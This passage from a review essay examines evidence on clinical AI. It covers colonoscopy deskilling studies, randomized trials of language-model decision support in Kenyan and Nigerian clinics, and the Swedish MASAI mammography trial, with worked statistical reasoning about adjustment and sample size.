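The study was observational, and other things besides the use of AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says the heavier workload could have left doctors more tired or with less time, and that other changes to how the centres worked may have played a part.

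The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The analysis adjusted for both age and sex, though it grouped age only as under 60 or 60 and over. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the groups may have differed in ways the analysis could not adjust for.

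The detection rate with AI, 25.3%, was higher than the unaided rate in the same months but lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced. One possible explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower both later rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI made doctors worse at detecting adenomas without it, and that earlier randomized trials therefore overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill had declined. Data from similar centres that did not introduce AI in those months could help decide between these explanations.

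*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a published objection that neither the number of adenomas per patient nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell statistically significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker than it sounds because adenomas per patient fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and advanced adenomas were so rare that the confidence interval includes a fall of nearly half.

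A better objection is that the study had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If they had hurried on the days without AI, that would suggest less effort or a heavier workload rather than a loss of skill.

The fall was also steeper among the female doctors. The combined detection rate for the five women fell from 37.5% before the AI to 22.4% after it, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's results account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Some of their high starting rate may have been luck, which would explain why their rate fell further, but not why the overall rate fell.

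The study makes it plausible that using AI lowered doctors' unaided detection, but is weak evidence that they lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on the question in its 2026 search.

However, a Japanese study found no decline in doctors' unaided detection. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection stayed high among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and did not change significantly among the others.

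Three years is a much better test of lasting effects than three months, but this study was also observational. A letter published in February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths, which would be a harm while the tool is on rather than a loss of skill. Such a large difference could also mean that the patients in the two kinds of room were less alike than they seemed, which would make the reassuring result less reliable.

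### Whether this applies to tools that show cases or sources

*Ontological deskilling* describes the usual account of deskilling, in which skills weaken when clinicians hand a task to a machine and lose the chance to repeat it and correct their mistakes. On this account, even if AI did cause the fall in Poland, a retrieval tool would have the same effect only if it took over a task that clinicians otherwise practise and they used it often.

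The polyp tool monitors the screen throughout the examination, so it does part of the detection. In the Siemens and contextflow systems, radiologists have to notice and mark the abnormal area before they can search. They keep practising detection, but get less practice at recalling which diseases could look like this. If clinicians lose skill only in the task the tool does for them, these radiologists would get worse at listing possible diseases from memory, but not at spotting haze or a nodule.

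When the Berlin radiologists had the search tool, they looked something up in nearly every reading. If they did the same in daily work, they would often search before trying to remember, which might weaken their own skill more than searching only when a scan puzzled them. But they would also see far more examples, which might strengthen it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The risk of deskilling seems greater with answer tools than with similar-case retrieval, because answer tools take over more of the work and many doctors use them regularly. A doctor who reads two guidelines has to find the relevant passages, notice where they disagree and decide which one fits the patient. An answer tool does all of this and presents a conclusion. Doctors who open the sources still get some of that practice, but there is little evidence on how often they do.

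The comparison with search tools is even weaker if the Polish doctors mainly made less effort when the AI was off. Finding polyps takes constant attention, and a doctor who relaxes will miss some without knowing it. By contrast, a radiologist who is puzzled by a scan and has no search tool knows that they need more information and can open a textbook.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and one without. These trials would work for measuring a short-lived drop in effort, but any lasting change in skill would carry over from one period to the next. Hospitals introducing a search tool could get a clearer answer by first giving it to a randomly chosen half of their residents. After six months, they could test all the residents without it on the same new scans, before giving the other half access.

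## What trials show about patients' health

No published trial of a retrieval tool appears to have measured patient outcomes. ALLIANCE and the other trials of answer tools used written cases or practice tasks, so they could not have affected any patient's health. Testing residents without a tool would show changes in their skill but not in their patients' health.

The closest evidence to a trial of effects on patients' health is a study of past records. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* tested a language model that searches guidelines and earlier cases before suggesting how urgently an emergency patient needs care. On real triage notes from one hospital, the model agreed with the expert consensus about as well as expert nurses did, and clearly better than a model without retrieval. In an exploratory analysis, it also identified more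 of the patients who became seriously ill than the first triage nurse had. But the patients had already received their care, so the study could not show whether using the model would improve their health. The researchers call for prospective studies that measure outcomes that matter to patients.

Evidence on patients' health therefore has to come from trials of other kinds of AI. Language models in Kenya and Nigeria checked clinicians' notes without searching for information, and a program in Sweden read mammograms.

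### A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

In 2026, Agweyu and colleagues published in Nature Medicine one of the first randomized trials to test whether a language model makes patients healthier. The trial took place at 16 primary care clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree and often have no senior colleague to ask.

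The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one if it has advice, and a red alert for a critical concern. The trial's methods describe a fixed prompt and no search step, so it is not a retrieval tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly identical version whose prompt contains a summary of relevant guidelines. The model is therefore given some guideline text, but it doesn't look anything up for the particular patient.

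In this cluster-randomized trial, the researchers randomly gave 52 officers the tool and left 51 without it, then enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

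Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not show that the tool helped patients. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, though a trial of this size could not rule out rare harms.

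### How adjustment reversed the result

Patients' raw odds of treatment failure were slightly higher when officers used AI (odds ratio 1.08), but the adjusted odds were lower. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but this figure is the adjusted change in the odds. The actual number of failures was higher with AI.

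The reversal is possible because the researchers randomized officers rather than clinics. With about six officers per clinic, chance and work schedules divided the clinics' patients very unevenly between the AI and control groups. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse.

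Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 20 of 400 (5.0%) | 44 of 1,100 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 1 of 100 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 45 of 1,200 (3.8%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse overall, because most of the AI group comes from the clinic with sicker patients. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. The trial's model also accounted for differences between officers, so one busy officer whose patients often did badly could not dominate a group's result.

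Adjusting for the clinic was the right choice, but it is hard to check how much differences between clinics affected the result, because the main paper doesn't give each clinic's failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of it comes from their statistical model, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all the clinics. Adjusting for patients' age, diagnosis and other details as well as clinic gave an odds ratio of 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03), so the trial is compatible with either a useful benefit or none.

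Some of the trial's practical problems could have hidden part of any benefit. A software error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool, and officers from both groups worked in the same clinics and could discuss their patients.

### Better notes and the same prescriptions

A panel of family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool were more likely to get higher ratings for an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), a comprehensive note (1.68) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). All three results were statistically significant. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the reviewers did not know which officers had used AI.

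The software also helped officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so their notes could have improved more than their care. What the officers prescribed is a better guide to the care they gave.

Prescribing differed little between the groups. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 79% in the control group and 76% in the AI group got antibiotics. The panel judged the decision correct for 46% in the control group and 42% in the AI group. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 5.5% of adults without the tool and 4.7% with it. They started treatment for 36 of the 153 patients diagnosed without the tool and 23 of the 132 diagnosed with it. None of these differences was statistically significant.

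Some of these comparisons are too small to be very informative. Only 59 patients got a malaria drug, and the interval for incorrect use runs from 0.17 to 3.43. The high blood pressure result is more informative because it covers about 5,600 adults, and its interval (0.67 to 1.08) makes a large increase in diagnoses unlikely.

Antibiotics did cost $0.15 less per patient in the group with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04 per patient. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software. If the saving is real, officers may have prescribed cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer. The typical visit took 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

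### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them. It rated 49.4% of the alerts as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

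Officers rejected only 232 alerts outright, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who followed the advice at least partly. An officer might, for example, add a missing blood pressure reading but still prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic. Since few of the alerts were unsafe, most of the unjustified responses were probably under-reliance, which could help explain why patients did not clearly benefit.

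However, the panel had only the written record. An officer may have left out a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, without writing down the reason.

A study of an earlier version found more harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 visits to the same clinics between July and September 2024, when officers still had to click a button to get advice. Physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the final notes no longer contained a risk from the officer's first version. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), the harmful advice most often concerned unsuitable drugs (46.2%) or left out a critical diagnosis (31.6%). The same paper reports that a follow-up review found no patient was harmed as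 a result.

On these figures, officers removed more risks than they added, but not by a wide margin. The counts do not show how serious each risk was. More than half of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes, even though officers changed nothing in 62% of visits. Some of the harmful recommendations may have matched what the officer already planned.

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own quality team had found no unsafe advice in an audit of 100 cases. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by that team's standards, only about one in 3,000 audits of this size would have found none. The two groups of reviewers almost certainly defined harm differently, so a hospital should ask who did the rating before relying on such a figure.

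### How many patients a trial needs

The Kenyan trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The factor 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the trial needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group.

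| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% | 1.75% | 46,200 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.37% | 0.28% | 63,000 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less information than these figures assume. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5, which gives 16,200 per group for a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. If a tenth of the patients dropped out, the trial would have had to enrol about 36,000 people in total, nearly four times as many as it did.

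The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. They write that failures were rarer than anticipated, but the control group's rate was 2.0%, as they had assumed. The problem was that they expected the tool to halve treatment failures, which was very optimistic for clinics where most patients get better anyway.

The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more), or a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. A trial of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall that small, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the tool does nothing.

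Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. NPR's story links this number to treatment failure, but it fits hospital admissions and deaths better. The last row of the table comes to 126,000 people in total before any allowance for clustering, and the paper gives more than 100,000 for rare serious events.

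Most trials of medical AI are much smaller than this. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found 19 randomized trials, with a median of 335 participants. At a failure rate of 2%, a trial of that size would have about three failures in each group, which is far too few to compare.

### Doctors who examined the same patients

The physicians who preferred the AI-assisted notes in Kenya had not met the patients. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors who met their patients would agree. They ran the preregistered study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025.

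A community health worker saw each of 660 patients and wrote a care plan. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) identify the model as GPT-4 in the description of their published data. The prompt contained the clinic's treatment rules, and the model did not retrieve anything.

A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient, made a separate plan and provided the treatment. This protected patients from bad advice, but it also prevented the AI from affecting anyone's health. Later, the doctor rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The study therefore measured the quality of decisions, using a better standard than written notes. Because of a software error in the first weeks, the researchers used the doctors' ratings only from late February onwards, which left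 about 450 patients.

The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients after seeing the advice, and said in 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The clinic doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered this share by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The share of plans with a missing drug fell by 2.5 points from 38%, while useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The most harmful plans may have become slightly rarer, but that result was borderline.

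Three academic doctors from Kano also reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients, with two doctors rating each set. The researchers had picked patients whose original plan looked especially harmful or whose plan had changed a lot, for better or worse.

| The same 59 patients | Academic doctors, who read the notes | Clinic doctors, who examined the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
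| Change after AI advice | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Original plan less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic doctors clearly preferred the revised plans, while the clinic doctors had no clear preference. With 59 patients, chance could explain some of the gap in errors, but it is less likely to explain the gap in how often the doctors considered each plan less harmful.

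Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure. Although the model's prompt made high blood pressure a low priority, the advice still led health workers to change their plans for these patients. The academic doctors valued the changes more than the clinic doctors did, and they may have been right, since untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later. But the clinic doctors had talked to the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came in with a sore leg would take a new pill every day.

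The clinic doctors could also be wrong. They compared each plan with their own diagnosis, so if the model identified something they had missed, they might have marked it as a mistake. Abaluck and colleagues therefore also offered laboratory tests to patients with symptoms of malaria, urinary tract infection or anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests.

| Condition | Patients who tested positive | Test ordered by health worker alone | Test ordered after AI advice | Test ordered by clinic doctor |
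|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The health workers ordered the right test for 19 of these 79 cases on their own, and for 20 after the AI's advice. The clinic doctors ordered it for only 16, so their low opinion of the AI's suggestions isn't conclusive. But the laboratory results don't support the academic doctors' enthusiasm either. After the advice, the health workers ordered 42 more tests for anaemia and urinary infection, only two of which were positive. They also ordered 30 fewer malaria tests, which was mostly sensible because malaria is rare in the dry season.

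One of the cancelled malaria tests would have been positive. The model had correctly advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug, which made the plan worse.

The health workers in the study were also hardly better than chance at telling good advice from bad. The model made an average of 3.8 suggestions per patient, and another model, GPT-5, compared each one with the clinic doctor's plan. Health workers had been told to adopt only the suggestions they agreed with. They followed about 37% of those that would have brought their plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

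Incomplete notes explain part of the problem. When the researchers replaced the health worker's account of the patient's symptoms and examination with the doctor's, the model's suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that conflicted with the doctor's plan. A retrieval tool that searched from the same incomplete notes would have the same difficulty.

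### Fewer errors, but similar recovery

In 2019 and 2020, Penda built its first decision support software into its record system, using decision trees rather than AI to remind officers of the guidelines for a few common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines, a process outcome, rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, although other quality programmes ran at the same time. Agweyu and colleagues report that older software of this kind can also improve adherence in poorer countries, but that its rules are rigid and it requires too much data entry.

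AI Consult covers far more conditions. Korom and colleagues first tested it in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where about half of the officers had the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 rated them, the AI group had 22% fewer treatment errors, another sign that the result depends on who or what does the rating. Some authors worked for Penda and some for OpenAI.

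In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

The two sets of results are consistent if most errors don't affect recovery. The published figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 55% of visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of patients in that group said they were still unwell. The tool prevented about seven treatment errors per 100 visits. The difference in recovery may not have been real, and if it was, the tool helped at most about one more patient in 200 recover. Many of the errors were problems such as missing follow-up advice, which matter to some patients but rarely affect recovery from a cold.

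Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the later trial, gives the same explanation in the University of Birmingham's article. Many primary care patients have conditions that go away without treatment, so even much better reasoning changes few outcomes. Some outcomes, such as the length of an emergency department stay, depend mostly on other things. Stays were equally long with and without SHAKED.

The drop in errors in the notes may also overstate the improvement in care. During the earlier study, the share of AI-group visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers improved their practice. The officers may have done so, but they may also have learned to write notes that did not trigger alerts.

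A 14-day follow-up misses some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the boy would probably have recovered from his cold within two weeks, and a trial might have counted the visit as a success. This is a single case, but a trial with a longer follow-up could show how often such cases occur.

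### Mammograms in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI that reads images in breast screening, where a missed diagnosis is usually discovered later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them find suspicious areas.

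The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. This number reflects patients' health much more closely than a reader's accuracy on stored images does. It is also harder to distort than the number of cancers found, which a program can raise by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone.

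Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 excludes an increase of more than 20%, but the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. At these rates, showing a reduction would take nearly 590,000 women per group.

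Screening with AI also detected a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with the same rate of false alarms and less work for radiologists. Even if the tool prevents no interval cancers, it benefits a hospital by giving its radiologists time for other patients.

In both the Kenyan and Swedish trials, the main result was a ratio a little below 1 with an interval that includes 1. The trials support different conclusions because only the Swedish researchers decided in advance how much worse the AI could be and still be acceptable. Agweyu and colleagues accept that the Kenyan trial, which set no such limit, cannot show that AI Consult is as safe as ordinary care. The tool also did not shorten visits, so the case for using it depends on patients getting better care.

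MASAI provides little evidence about similar-case retrieval, because part of the program's effect came from setting how many radiologists read each mammogram, which a search tool doesn't do. The trial also has no results yet on whether fewer women die.

### What a trial of a retrieval tool could measure

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the dilemma in choosing an outcome. Researchers can easily link a process outcome to the tool, but patients care more about outcomes such as survival, which depend on many other things.

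One solution is to study patients at higher risk. *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, a registry entry from the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup, describes a randomized trial of advice from ChatGPT-5, a general chatbot, for patients with critical illnesses such as sepsis and respiratory failure. If 20% of such patients died without the tool and 15% with it, a trial would need about 900 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% is the same relative improvement, but a trial would need 10,800 patients per group to detect it.

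Trials could also collect outcomes from ordinary hospital records instead of phoning patients. A hospital system the size of Duke Health could introduce a tool like Scout to a random half of its clinicians first, then count admissions and deaths among all its clinicians' patients. Such a trial could include 100,000 patients at little extra cost.

Neither approach works well for similar-case retrieval, because the diseases it helps with most are rare. Researchers could instead measure whether patients get a treatment that earlier trials have shown to work. For idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, this would be drugs that slow the scarring rather than long-term steroids. A trial could randomly assign radiologists to work with or without the search tool, and a panel could judge six months later whether each patient had received the right treatment. About 290 patients per group would be enough to detect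 a rise from 70% to 80% in the share who had, before adjusting for clustering.

This would still be a process outcome, but one with a known connection to health. The Nigerian results suggest that, in addition to the radiologists' reports, the panel should have biopsy results, later scans and the findings of a doctor who examined the patient.
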